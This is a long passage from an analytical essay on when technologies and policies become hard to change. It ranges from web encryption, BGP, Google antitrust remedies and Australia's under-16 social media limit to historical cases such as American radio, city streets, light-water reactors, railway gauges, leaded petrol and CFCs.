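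Routing has a more serious weakness. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, each of which announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. The protocol they use, BGP, has no built-in way to check these announcements. In February 2008 Pakistan's main telephone company tried to block YouTube within the country by announcing a false route to some of its addresses. The announcement leaked abroad, other networks accepted it, and YouTube was unreachable in much of the world for about two hours.

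Engineers published a design for securing BGP in 2000. A simpler system, which began operating in 2011, lets the holder of some addresses publish a signed statement of which network may announce them. Other networks can then reject announcements that conflict with it. Such statements did not cover half of the routes in the old address format until 2024, and they only confirm where a route should end. A network can still announce a false path to that endpoint, and very few networks use the standard that would prevent this.

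These differences depend mainly on who has to act and who benefits. A website that installs a certificate protects its visitors immediately, since their browsers have supported encryption for years. Signing a route protects an address holder only on networks that check signatures. A company that adopts IPv6 gains little until most others have done the same. A few browser makers could also put pressure on every website at once, but nobody could put similar pressure on every network. Routing security improved faster after about 2019, when several of the largest carriers began rejecting invalid routes, which suggests that a few powerful companies can sometimes make up for weak incentives.

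### Section 230 and the Digital Markets Act

Congress has made only one major change to Section 230. In April 2018 it removed the section's protection from services that knowingly assist sex trafficking. Some sites responded by closing whole sections, including Craigslist, which dropped its personal ads. Prosecutors had seized the law's main target, a classified-ads site called Backpage, under existing law a few days before the president signed the new one. Congress's auditors reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new criminal offence only once, and that the trade had partly moved to sites abroad, where it was harder to investigate.

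In May 2025 Congress took a different approach, without changing Section 230's wording. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours after the person in it reports that it was published without their consent. For this one kind of material, the act creates the sort of duty to act on complaints that Kenneth Zeran argued for in 1997.

Europe went further with the Digital Markets Act, which since March 2024 has required a few very large companies, called gatekeepers, to follow rules written in advance, so regulators don't have to prove a monopoly case each time. For example, Apple must allow other app stores on iPhones, and phones must offer a choice of browser. Mozilla reported that daily use of Firefox on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France after the choice appeared, though Firefox started from a very small share and remained far behind Safari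 and Chrome.

The United States has no equivalent. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that Congress never regulated the markets for search, browsers and app stores, and that officials now rely on laws written for other purposes. They compare this to badly written software, in which each new feature takes more work to add than the last. The comparison is plausible, but Europe's experience suggests that the obstacle is largely political, since the companies and their technology are the same there.

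### Breaking up Google

American governments instead used antitrust law, most of which is more than a century old. In August 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine their default. The Department of Justice described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which monopoly profits paid for the deals that preserved the monopoly. This closely resembles increasing returns, though money drives the process as well as users.

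In his September 2025 decision on remedies, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors and barred it from insisting on exclusive deals. But he refused to make Google sell Chrome, to require screens offering a choice of search engine or to ban the payments (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). William Kovacic, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, told Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* that judges in such cases know their rulings must survive an appeal.

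Both sides appealed. In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, state governments warn that without such a ban Google will stay "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct." Google wants the whole verdict overturned, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Google had about 90 per cent of the search market in March 2025, according to Entrepreneur. The two sides were still arguing in October 2026 about how to carry out the remedies, so it is too early to credit the remedies with any change in that share.

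The advertising case is more revealing because it concerns DoubleClick, which Google bought in 2008. The government most wanted to separate two products from Google, an exchange where companies trade ad space and a system that publishers use to sell it. Both grew out of that purchase. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised both markets. NewsNation's *Google’s digital ad network declared an illegal monopoly* quotes the finding that buying DoubleClick helped Google gain monopoly power, but that the government "failed to show" that the purchase itself was anticompetitive.

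On 2 September 2026, Judge Brinkema declined to order a sale. Google must instead change how its auctions work, "without changing who owns it" (PPC Land, 2026). The judge drew on proposals that, according to Digiday, included limits on favouring Google's own products, data sharing with publishers, and equal treatment for rival exchanges. Federal enforcers have failed in all three of their attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

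The third was a case against Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. A judge dismissed it in November 2025 after finding that Meta no longer had a monopoly, because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. So new competitors had changed the market while the government was still in court.

In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission could have tried to block the merger of Google and DoubleClick before the companies had combined any of their operations. Almost nineteen years later, the government had proved two monopolies but still could not force a sale. Ownership seems to have become more fixed than anything else, although courts have always been reluctant to break up companies and might also have refused in 2008.

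### Australia's age limit

Age limits on social media are the newest large test of whether an established technology can still be changed. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. The platforms removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, published by eSafety, the regulator that enforces the law.

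That number makes the law look more effective than it has been so far. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports on surveys of children aged 10 to 15, conducted just before or as the law took effect and again about three months later. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. eSafety reported separately that the share who had recently used social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. Another survey by the regulator, described in The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026), found a larger drop in accounts, from 49.7 to 31.3 per cent.

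An independent study's results are closer to the more modest figures. University of Newcastle researchers followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85 per cent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms after three months. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) adds that daily use declined slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds.

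Half of the children who kept an account told eSafety's researchers that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another 18 per cent had gone through an age check that got their age wrong. Clever evasion therefore does not seem to be the main reason they kept their accounts. One unwelcome result was that the share of parents who did not know their child had recently used social media rose from 23 to 33 per cent.

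A network effect makes social media hard for one child to give up while their friends are all using it, but there were early, hopeful signs that this effect might be weakening. Before the law, 85 per cent of children agreed that most people their age used social media, and three months later 74 per cent did. The share who thought that those without it were missing out fell from 43 to 36 per cent. If those beliefs continue to weaken, staying off may become easier, but three months is too short a time to know.

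The law has needed strengthening. MLex (2026) reported in August that the regulator had told a Senate inquiry it would probably lose in court because it could not make companies hand over key documents. The government had already proposed to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand this evidence, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). In November the High Court heard two constitutional challenges, one of them from Reddit (ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026)). TikTok received the first fine in December 2026, a year after the law took effect, for allegedly hindering an investigation (The Queenslander's *TikTok first to be fined under social media age ban* (2026)).

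### Changing a rule and changing the outcome

A legislature can change a rule late in a technology's life without changing much of what people experience. The table separates the two.

| Late change | Did the rule or design change? | Did the outcome change? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted web pages | Yes, mostly between 2016 and 2020 | Yes, eavesdropping became much harder |
| IPv6 | Half of Google's users by 2026 | Little that most users would notice |
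| GDPR | Yes, in 2018 | Outside companies on websites fell, then recovered within months |
| Apple's tracking prompt | Yes, in 2021 | Yes, though Meta's revenue soon recovered |
| Third-party cookies | Blocked in Safari and Firefox, but not in Chrome | Partly |
| Google's advertising business | New conduct rules in 2026, same owner | Too early to tell |
| Australia's age limit | Yes, in 2025 | Fewer accounts, only slightly less use |

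Laws proved easier to change than advocates of a closing window usually suggest, at least outside the United States. Australia's age limit for social networks took effect about a year after parliament passed it, some two decades after the networks became popular. The set of companies that had to carry out the new rules had become hard to change, and those companies often had good commercial reasons to act slowly. The changes with the clearest effects came from organisations that controlled something everyone else relied on and did not need tracking to fund it. Apple could change what every app on its phones was allowed to do, and Let's Encrypt could remove a cost that every small website faced.

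These later changes weaken the claim that the freedom to change a technology never returns, but they give governments little reason to plan on waiting. Nobody in 1996 could have counted on a phone maker having its own reasons to restrict advertisers, or on a nonprofit giving certificates away. The changes also did not undo earlier harm. For two decades, anyone who controlled the connection could see most of what people read on the web, and encrypting it in 2017 did not protect traffic that somebody had already recorded.

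## How quickly did radio, cars and other technologies settle, and could they be changed later?

The commercial internet is only about thirty years old, so nobody can yet tell which of its arrangements are permanent. Among older technologies, American radio, cars, nuclear reactors, railways, leaded petrol and CFC gases each settled into a main arrangement, some within a few years and others over decades. People later changed most of these arrangements at least in part, but sometimes only after a very long delay.

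### American radio

Regular broadcasting began in the United States in 1920 and was not very commercial at first. McChesney (1991), in *An Almost Incredible Absurdity for a Democracy*, reports that more than 200 non-profit stations, about two-fifths of the total, were on the air in 1925. Colleges and universities ran many of them. Companies that owned stations mostly wanted publicity for their other products, and few people expected advertising to pay for radio.

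In 1926 a federal judge ruled against the Commerce Department's system of licensing stations. About 200 new stations then went on the air, often on frequencies already in use. Congress rushed through the Radio Act of 1927 as an emergency measure and hardly discussed what kind of broadcasting the country should have. The act set up a Federal Radio Commission, initially for one year, to license stations in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Senate's version had given priority to land-grant colleges, state institutions founded with the help of federal land. Senator Wallace White later recalled, in the Congressional Record (1934), that negotiators from the two houses dropped this priority because religious and other groups were asking for the same treatment.

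The commission made the most important choice in August 1928, after private meetings with commercial broadcasters and radio engineers. It reserved 40 of the 90 available channels for powerful stations, each with a frequency to itself nationwide. The other 600 or so stations had to share the remaining 50 channels.

The commission also wanted fewer stations. Licences lasted three months, and when one ran out, anyone could apply for the frequency. The commission usually divided the hours between the applicants, giving most of the time to the one it considered worthier, often a commercial station with better equipment. A college station left with a few hours a week found it harder to raise money, so it was weaker when the next challenger applied. The commission rarely had to refuse a renewal outright, yet by the autumn of 1929 there were over 100 fewer stations.

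The two national networks, NBC and CBS, gained most. They had 6.4 per cent of stations in 1927, and by 1931 they accounted for nearly 70 per cent of American broadcasting, measured by hours and power. By 1934 non-profit stations had 2 per cent of broadcast time.

Organised opposition appeared only after the 1928 order, when people could hear what commercial radio was like. Educators, trade unions, a Catholic religious order and the American Civil Liberties Union wanted reform. In 1931 Senator Simeon Fess proposed reserving 15 per cent of channels for education. In 1934 Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield proposed reserving 25 per cent for non-profit stations, which meant cancelling every licence and reallocating the channels within six months.

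Senator Clarence Dill led the opposition to the amendment in the debate of 15 May 1934. A powerful station cost $100,000 to $200,000 to build and about as much each year to run, and few colleges or churches could afford this. The amendment therefore allowed non-profit stations to sell airtime. Dill calculated that they would have to sell 60 to 75 per cent of their valuable airtime, so stations would change owners but carry much the same advertising. He also noted that by January 1932 the commission had considered 81 applications from educational institutions for better facilities and had refused only ten. The low number of refusals is less reassuring than it seems, because it leaves out stations that had given up by then.

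The Senate rejected the amendment by 42 votes to 23, and even Fess voted against it. Congress instead told a new regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), to study fixed shares for non-profit radio. The FCC opened hearings that October, as the National Association of Broadcasters' *NAB Reports* (1934) announced. It advised against the idea in January 1935.

McChesney dates radio's economic settlement to 1932 or 1933 and its political settlement to 1934. He sides firmly with the reformers but concedes that they never seriously threatened the industry. I think it is more useful to ask when they could have won. In 1927 the networks were small and Congress was already writing the law, but hardly anyone foresaw what commercial radio would become. By 1931 many people knew and disliked it, but the networks had affiliates across the country and one of the most effective lobbies in Washington.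 The reformers had perhaps three years after people began to see what commercial radio was becoming and before the networks were entrenched.

### Britain's choice and America's second chance

Britain settled on a different system, which shows that radio did not have to depend on advertising. In 1922 makers of radio sets formed the British Broadcasting Company, which was funded mainly by a licence fee that listeners paid and a share of the price of sets. After two official inquiries, the government turned it into a public corporation, the BBC, at the start of 1927. The licence fee also met Dill's objection about money, which the American reformers never really answered. Dill himself suggested charging commercial stations for their frequencies and using the money to fund a government educational station, but Congress did not take this up.

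The British arrangement hardened as well. The BBC had no domestic commercial competitor in television until 1955 or in radio until 1973.

US broadcasting could still be changed after the defeat of 1934, so McChesney goes too far in arguing that it decided the future of television as well as radio. In 1945 the FCC reserved 20 channels for education on the new FM band, and in 1952 it reserved television channels too. In *To Serve the Public Interest*, Blakely (1979) describes working for a Ford Foundation fund that helped universities and community groups start stations on these channels. From 1948 the FCC also licensed non-commercial stations that belonged to no school, church or union, according to Macmillan's *Nonprofit Radio and NPR*. The first licence went to the founder of Pacifica, a group of stations that often challenged the government. Congress began regular federal funding in 1967.

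The commercial system remained in place. Public stations arrived late and stayed much smaller than the networks. But they did get a reserved share of the spectrum, roughly what Wagner and Hatfield had wanted, because the FM and television bands were nearly empty and the FCC could set channels aside there without taking a licence from anyone.

### Who could use the street

At the start of the twentieth century, Americans walked, sold goods and played in city streets, and most people held fast drivers responsible for the consequences. In 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was ten miles an hour. Norton (2007) points out in *Street Rivals* that the car's main advantage was speed, so drivers who used it as intended were breaking the customary rules of the street.

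The conflict became deadly as cars multiplied. Probably well over 210,000 Americans died in traffic accidents between 1920 and 1929, and about three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians. Newspapers usually blamed drivers. Norton writes in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* that many people saw motorists as tyrants who took away others' freedom.

The main alternative was a device called a governor, which would stop a car from going above a set speed. In Cincinnati in 1923, about 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for an ordinance requiring governors that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and their allies paid for a large campaign against it, and voters defeated it by about seven to one. The idea still had support after the vote. In a survey published in 1926, 318 police chiefs favoured governors and 161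 opposed them.

The Cincinnati petition frightened the car industry into trying to change what people thought a street was for. The industry promoted the word "jaywalker". A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so the word ridiculed people who crossed in the middle of a block for not knowing how to behave in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling pedestrians that they were jaywalking. At a New York parade, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly hit a clown playing a jaywalker. From 1924 the carmakers' association, whose spokesman had already blamed pedestrians for most accidents, also offered to analyze local accidents for newspapers. Reporters filled in its forms, and it sent back statistics and conclusions about who was at fault.

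Los Angeles turned the new idea into law. A commission led by Studebaker's top salesman in the region hired Miller McClintock, a 29-year-old doctoral student, to draft a traffic code. From January 1925 the code required pedestrians downtown to use crosswalks and obey signals. Earlier rules like these had failed because people ignored them, and in Kansas City some women had attacked policemen with their parasols. So the Los Angeles police began by blowing whistles at offenders, who usually went back to the kerb embarrassed while onlookers laughed. The code became a model for other cities, and by 1930 most Americans agreed that busy streets were mainly for cars.

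Some historians think the public simply preferred cars, and there is some evidence for this. The number of passenger cars in the country rose from about 8 million in 1920 to 23 million in 1929, and the Cincinnati vote was not close. But many people who wanted a car might also have accepted a slower one if everyone else's had been slower too. Norton shows that the industry worked hard to prevent such a limit on speed, though it is difficult to say how much of the change the industry caused.

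Cities changed their rules and habits before they rebuilt their streets, so in 1925 a council could have reversed these changes with an ordinance and some policing. Forty years later it would also have had to deal with motorways, car parks and suburbs that people could reach only by car.

### Car safety in 1966

For decades after this, American safety campaigns focused on how people drove and walked, and manufacturers largely decided how safe to make their cars. Ford sold seat belts as an option in 1956, but few customers bought them. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed car design for many deaths and injuries. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and the scandal that followed helped create an opportunity for legislation. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966.

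The act gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. Within two years manufacturers had to fit seat belts, padded interiors and steering columns that collapse in a crash instead of piercing the driver. The government's road-safety agency later estimated that vehicle safety technology had saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, over half of them through seat belts. About 400,000 Americans had died on the roads during the ten-year delay after Ford first offered belts, and belts would have saved many of them.

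A late law could still change cars because owners replaced them every ten or fifteen years and a handful of companies made nearly all of them. Streets aren't replaced that way, and most still follow the pattern of the 1920s, although some European cities began giving residential streets back to pedestrians in the 1970s and New York repealed its ban on jaywalking in 2024. Speed governors have also partly returned. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include a system that detects the speed limit and warns the driver or slows the car, though the driver can override it.

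### Light-water reactors

A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry away heat, and usually a moderator to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Some other early designs used gas as the coolant and graphite as the moderator. Others used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and lets a reactor run on natural uranium.

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that a US law passed after the Second World War gave the government a monopoly on nuclear fuel, which in effect ruled out private nuclear power. Congress relaxed this strict early rule only eight years later, in 1954, but its replacement had mixed results.

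By then the US Navy had already favoured light water. Hyman Rickover, the officer who ran its reactor programme, needed a reactor compact enough for a submarine, and the *Nautilus* put to sea with a light-water reactor in January 1955. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it adapted a design meant for an aircraft carrier. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

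Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, uses this history as an example of lock-in. He argues that engineers considered light water inferior to other designs, and that it came to dominate largely because the Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors had "seemed poised to dominate", according to Nuclear Engineering International, and Britain had opened a gas-cooled station a year before Shippingport.

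Manufacturers then extended light water's lead. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price, and Westinghouse made similar offers. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these early contracts, but dozens of orders followed. France switched from its own gas-cooled design to light water in 1969. More than four-fifths of the world's reactors now use light water. The main design took fifteen to twenty years to settle after the first nuclear electricity in 1951.

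It is harder to show that the wrong design won. Nobody has operated the alternatives on anything like the same scale, so early estimates of their merits remain largely untested. The evidence is mixed. Canada's heavy-water reactors worked well, but Britain's advanced gas-cooled station at Dungeness, ordered in 1965, did not produce electricity until 1983. Long experience with light-water reactors may by now have made them the better choice, even if they were not the best one in 1955. Economists had much the same difficulty with the QWERTY keyboard.

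The choice of light-water reactors has lasted. China began commercially operating a new kind of gas-cooled reactor in 2023, but most reactors under construction still use light water.

The choice of coolant did not prevent people from making reactors safer. Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the clearest example of his dilemma, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that nuclear power's safety record outside the Soviet Union has been very good, because a small number of expert organisations run the plants, engineers can add several layers of protection, and almost nobody opposes strict controls in principle. The article estimates that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, will cause no radiation deaths. It estimates about 4,000 eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl, compared with 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone from pollution by American coal-fired power stations.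 It also warns that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of very rare disasters, and that the United States still has no permanent solution for nuclear waste.

### Railway gauge

A railway's gauge is the distance between its rails. George Stephenson, the English engineer who built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway of 1830, chose roughly the gauge he knew from coal-mine wagonways, and eventually made it 4 feet 8½ inches. The economic historian Douglas Puffert found that builders of new lines usually copied the gauge of a neighbouring line or of the railway where they had trained, because trains could then run from one line to another and the equipment was already on sale. Several early American lines bought English locomotives and adopted their gauge.

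This process led railroads to agree on a gauge locally but not nationally. Most of the American South copied the five-foot gauge that a South Carolina line had used since the early 1830s. The Erie Railroad in New York chose six feet. Many engineers thought a gauge somewhat wider than Stephenson's would be better, and differences between regions caused few problems while most traffic was local. By about 1850 North America had a patchwork of gauges, each used on a growing amount of track.

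Long-distance trade made it worthwhile for owners of lines with minority gauges to convert. Where two gauges met, workers had to unload every wagon or lift it onto different wheels. As more freight crossed those boundaries, these owners lost more business, and they converted one after another. The South was the last large region to convert.

Railways in the American South prepared for months. Because the two gauges were so close, crews had to move only one rail, by three inches. They drove spikes in advance at the new position, removed some of the old ones, and altered locomotives and wagons so that workers could shift the wheels inwards quickly. On 31 May and 1 June 1886, the railways stopped most traffic and crews moved the rail on more than 11,000 miles of track. The railways chose the Pennsylvania Railroad's gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, which was close enough to the standard gauge for trains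 to use both.

Of these cases, this is the best evidence that latitude can return. A system more than fifty years old, with thousands of miles of iron and steel track, changed over in two days. But the railways had unusual advantages. They already belonged to a cartel that set freight rates and could agree on a date, and they expected to profit. Much of the benefit did go to their owners. The economist Daniel Gross later found that the conversion moved freight from steamships to railways but did not increase the total, probably because the cartel kept its prices up.

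Conversion could take far longer when the gauges differed more or owners did not cooperate. Britain's Great Western Railway began with a seven-foot gauge in 1838 and did not finish converting until 1892, although Parliament had made the narrower gauge the standard for most new lines in 1846. Australian colonies chose different gauges in the 1850s, and passengers between Sydney and Melbourne had to change trains at the border until 1962. Spain kept its wide gauge on existing lines but built its first high-speed line, opened in 1992, to the international standard. Like the FCC with the FM band, the Spanish government found it easier to choose again on a new network than to convert the old one.

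### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which is when fuel burns too early and wastes power. Filling stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923, although doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and New York and several other places banned the fuel.

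The makers of leaded petrol suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, held a conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, also wanted it off the market. An expert committee studied the question for about seven months and examined some 250 men. In January 1926 it reported that there were no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might still prove harmful and asked for more research. Sales resumed, and for the next forty years scientists paid by the industry did most of the research.

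The country therefore had an unusually clear chance to decide. The product was three years old, its makers had stopped selling it, and experts had described the danger. There were other ways to prevent knocking, including blending petrol with alcohol, but alcohol was more expensive and General Motors could not patent it. This is close to what Liebowitz and Margolis called third-degree path dependence, because people knew enough to avoid a bad choice.

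The move away from leaded petrol came almost by accident. In 1970 Congress ordered large cuts in the exhaust gases that cause smog. Lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers used to meet the new limits, so from 1974 the government required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol for the new cars. Evidence about lead had also improved. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson had argued that ordinary Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural. Separate regulations began to reduce the amount of lead in leaded petrol, and demand for it fell as old cars were scrapped. The average level of lead in Americans' blood dropped by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

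Other countries took longer. Octel, a British company later renamed Innospec, became the last large maker of the additive, and in 2010 it admitted bribing foreign officials to protect its sales. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, ninety-six years after Henderson's warning.

The delay harmed many people. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had blood-lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre in early childhood, a level that health authorities had come to treat as a cause for concern. Such exposure can permanently reduce intelligence, so removing the lead later did not repair the damage.

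### CFCs

Midgley also helped to invent chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in 1928. Refrigerators at the time used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could injure or kill people if they leaked. CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers adopted them in the 1930s and later used them in air conditioners, spray cans and foam.

Nobody could have been expected to foresee that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs survive long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. *Social Control of Technological Risks* classes this among cases in which scientists discover a new way for something familiar to cause harm. Governments usually find these cases harder to deal with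 than new technologies with familiar dangers, because the science is still uncertain when it first threatens an established industry.

Even so, governments responded quickly. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, which those countries largely achieved by 1996. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol.

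The chemical company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It opposed early controls, but by 1986 it supported an international limit, and in 1988 it promised to stop making them. DuPont had been researching substitutes and could expect to sell them at higher prices once CFCs were scarce. The Montreal Protocol could be revised as knowledge improved, much as Collingridge recommended. One group of substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the protocol to reduce those too.

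CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so the thirteen-year delay between Molina and Rowland's paper and the treaty had lasting effects. Scientists expect that the ozone layer over Antarctica won't recover until around 2066.

### What made late change possible

The dates in the table are approximate, especially for when an arrangement settled.

| Case | Introduced | Main arrangement settled | Alternative that lost | Later reversal |
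|---|---|---|---|---|
| US radio | 1920 | 1928–1934 | A quarter of channels for non-profit stations | Partial: reserved FM channels in 1945, television in 1952 |
| British radio | 1922 | 1927 | Commercial stations | Commercial television in 1955, radio in 1973 |
| Cars in US cities | 1890s | 1925–1930 | Shared streets and speed governors | Car design from 1966, streets only in places |
| Power reactors | 1951 | 1965–1970 | Gas-cooled and heavy-water designs | None on a large scale |
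| North American railway gauge | 1830 | Regional patchwork by about 1850 | One gauge from the start | Complete: the South converted in 1886 |
| Leaded petrol in the US | 1923 | 1926 | Alcohol blends | Phase-out from the 1970s, ban in 1996 |
| CFCs | About 1930 | By the 1950s | Older, more dangerous gases | Complete in industrial countries by 1996 |

Most of these technologies settled within about twenty years, which gives some support to the claim that the room for change shrinks within years rather than decades. But the range is wide. Leaded petrol took three years, because a single committee's report settled the matter, while the car took about thirty. For both American radio and the car, the decisive period was much shorter than the full process. Radio changed most between 1928 and 1931, and streets changed most between the Cincinnati vote and 1930.

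Nearly every late change required a substitute, but having one was not enough. Refiners could have used alcohol instead of lead in 1925. Having few producers did not always make change easier either. It helped regulators with CFCs and car safety, but the few companies behind leaded petrol used their position to control the research. Clear evidence was also not enough, since American doctors understood lead poisoning long before anyone removed lead from petrol.

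In each successful change, some powerful company either gained or could limit its losses. Southern railways wanted through traffic, carmakers needed fuel that would not ruin their converters, and DuPont had substitutes to sell. Change was also easier when the old equipment wore out soon, as cars and refrigerators do, or when a new network gave people a fresh start. By contrast, commercial radio stations stood to lose their licences under the Wagner–Hatfield amendment and would have got nothing in return.

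Another process works against hardening. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that people who want controls often lose at first, but their case tends to improve as a technology grows, because the harm becomes larger and easier to prove and engineers find cheaper ways to reduce it. Cars followed this pattern. Later controls do little for people already irreversibly harmed, such as children who breathed lead.

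### Which cases people remember

These examples are a biased sample. Historians write about radio and city streets because people still argue about how they turned out, and they seldom write about a technology that people easily redesigned ten years in. Suppose that 20 of every 100 technologies quickly become hard to change, and that historians write about 15 of those 20 but only 5 of the other 80. Three-quarters of the technologies they write about would then have quickly become hard to change, compared with only a fifth of all technologies.

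Collingridge's own evidence had this bias, since it came mainly from nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the car, which were among the most troublesome technologies of the 1960s and 1970s. The bias can also favor successes, such as the Montreal Protocol, which people remember because it worked.

Lists of technologies that became hard to change can leave out genetic engineering, which was regulated early. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that they might create dangerous microbes. Leading researchers called for a voluntary pause, and in February 1975 participants at a meeting in Asilomar, California, proposed safety rules. According to Issues in Science and Technology, federal guidelines followed in June 1976. On the evening they were released, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on whether to allow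 the work at Harvard and MIT. A local review board met twice a week through the autumn, and in February 1977 the city adopted stricter rules than the federal ones, including regular laboratory inspections. The city acted before there was much of an industry to resist, and its rules evidently did not drive the industry away, since Cambridge later became a centre of biotechnology.

The same article contrasts this with the polygraph, or lie detector, which California police officer John Larson tried on a real case in 1921. Courts were sceptical from the start, but employers liked it. By 1983, organisations outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year in the United States for hiring, despite little scientific evidence that the tests worked. The article calls this an "unchecked propagation" of an unreliable technology. That fairly describes the first sixty years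 or so, but in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using the test to screen job applicants.

Hindsight also affects the choice of dates, since a writer can choose accurate ones that make radio seem to have settled quickly or slowly. The process took about a year if measured from the Radio Act of 1927 to the order of 1928, but 15 years if measured from 1920 to the FCC's report in 1935.

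Hand-picked cases can still disprove a universal claim. The Southern railways show that an old system can change quickly, but not how often this happens. To measure that, a researcher would have to choose technologies or laws by a fixed rule, without knowing how they turned out, and then count how many changed and when.

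## What do studies of many cases show about how long early choices last?

Economists have counted the firms in dozens of new industries and followed hundreds of policies for decades after a vote. Their samples are much less selective than a list of famous technologies, though none is random. These studies suggest that product designs often settle within about ten to thirty years and that the result of a close vote can still matter a century later. Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan-British scholar of innovation, argues, however, that the main opening for social change comes midway through a technological revolution.

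### Dominant designs

In 1978 William Abernathy and James Utterback, who studied innovation in manufacturing, argued that firms in a new industry usually begin by making very different products, because nobody yet knows what customers want. Eventually one combination of features, which they called the dominant design, wins so much of the market that other firms have to copy it. Firms then compete mainly on price and buy machines that make this design cheaply but are of little use for anything else. Ford had specialised so heavily in the Model T that replacing it in 1927 stopped most of the company's car production for about six months.

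If Abernathy and Utterback were right, a firm's survival should also depend on when it entered the industry. In *Dominant designs and the survival of firms* (1995), Suárez and Utterback tested this on six industries: typewriters, cars, televisions, television tubes, transistors and electronic calculators. They used survival analysis, which estimates the chance that a firm will leave an industry in a given year if it has lasted until then. The arrival of a dominant design strongly affected survival, and firms that entered afterwards generally did worse.

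They date the typewriter's dominant design to 1906 and the car's to 1923, each about thirty years after the first American makers began selling. The electronic calculator took only about ten years. David dates the lock-in of the QWERTY layout to the mid-1890s, so typists apparently settled on a keyboard about a decade before manufacturers settled on the rest of the machine.

These dates are less certain than they seem. Suárez and Utterback chose them in hindsight from what experts knew of each industry, and someone who already knows when firms started failing may favor a date close to that. This kind of study also cannot show how often products stay open to change, because an industry in which no design ever won has no date.

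### When newcomers stop arriving

The economist Steven Klepper relied on the number of producers, which is easier to observe. In 1982 he and Michael Gort published a study of 46 new products in the United States. On average, a product had only a few makers for about 14 years, and then many new firms entered over about ten years. Entry then slowed, and in many industries most of the firms disappeared.

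Klepper later argued that this can happen without a dominant design. Suppose an improvement to a car factory costs $100,000 a year and saves $10 per car. A company that makes 50,000 cars a year gains $400,000, but one that makes 5,000 loses $50,000. Large firms therefore improve faster, prices fall, and small firms and newcomers can't compete. Under this explanation, an industry can close to new owners while its products are still changing a lot.

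The two approaches can also give very different dates for the same industry. Utterback and Suárez found that the number of American carmakers peaked at about 75 in 1923. Klepper, who included many small and short-lived firms that they left out, found a peak of about 270 in 1909. Estimates of when the car industry closed to newcomers could therefore differ by fourteen years depending on which firms are counted.

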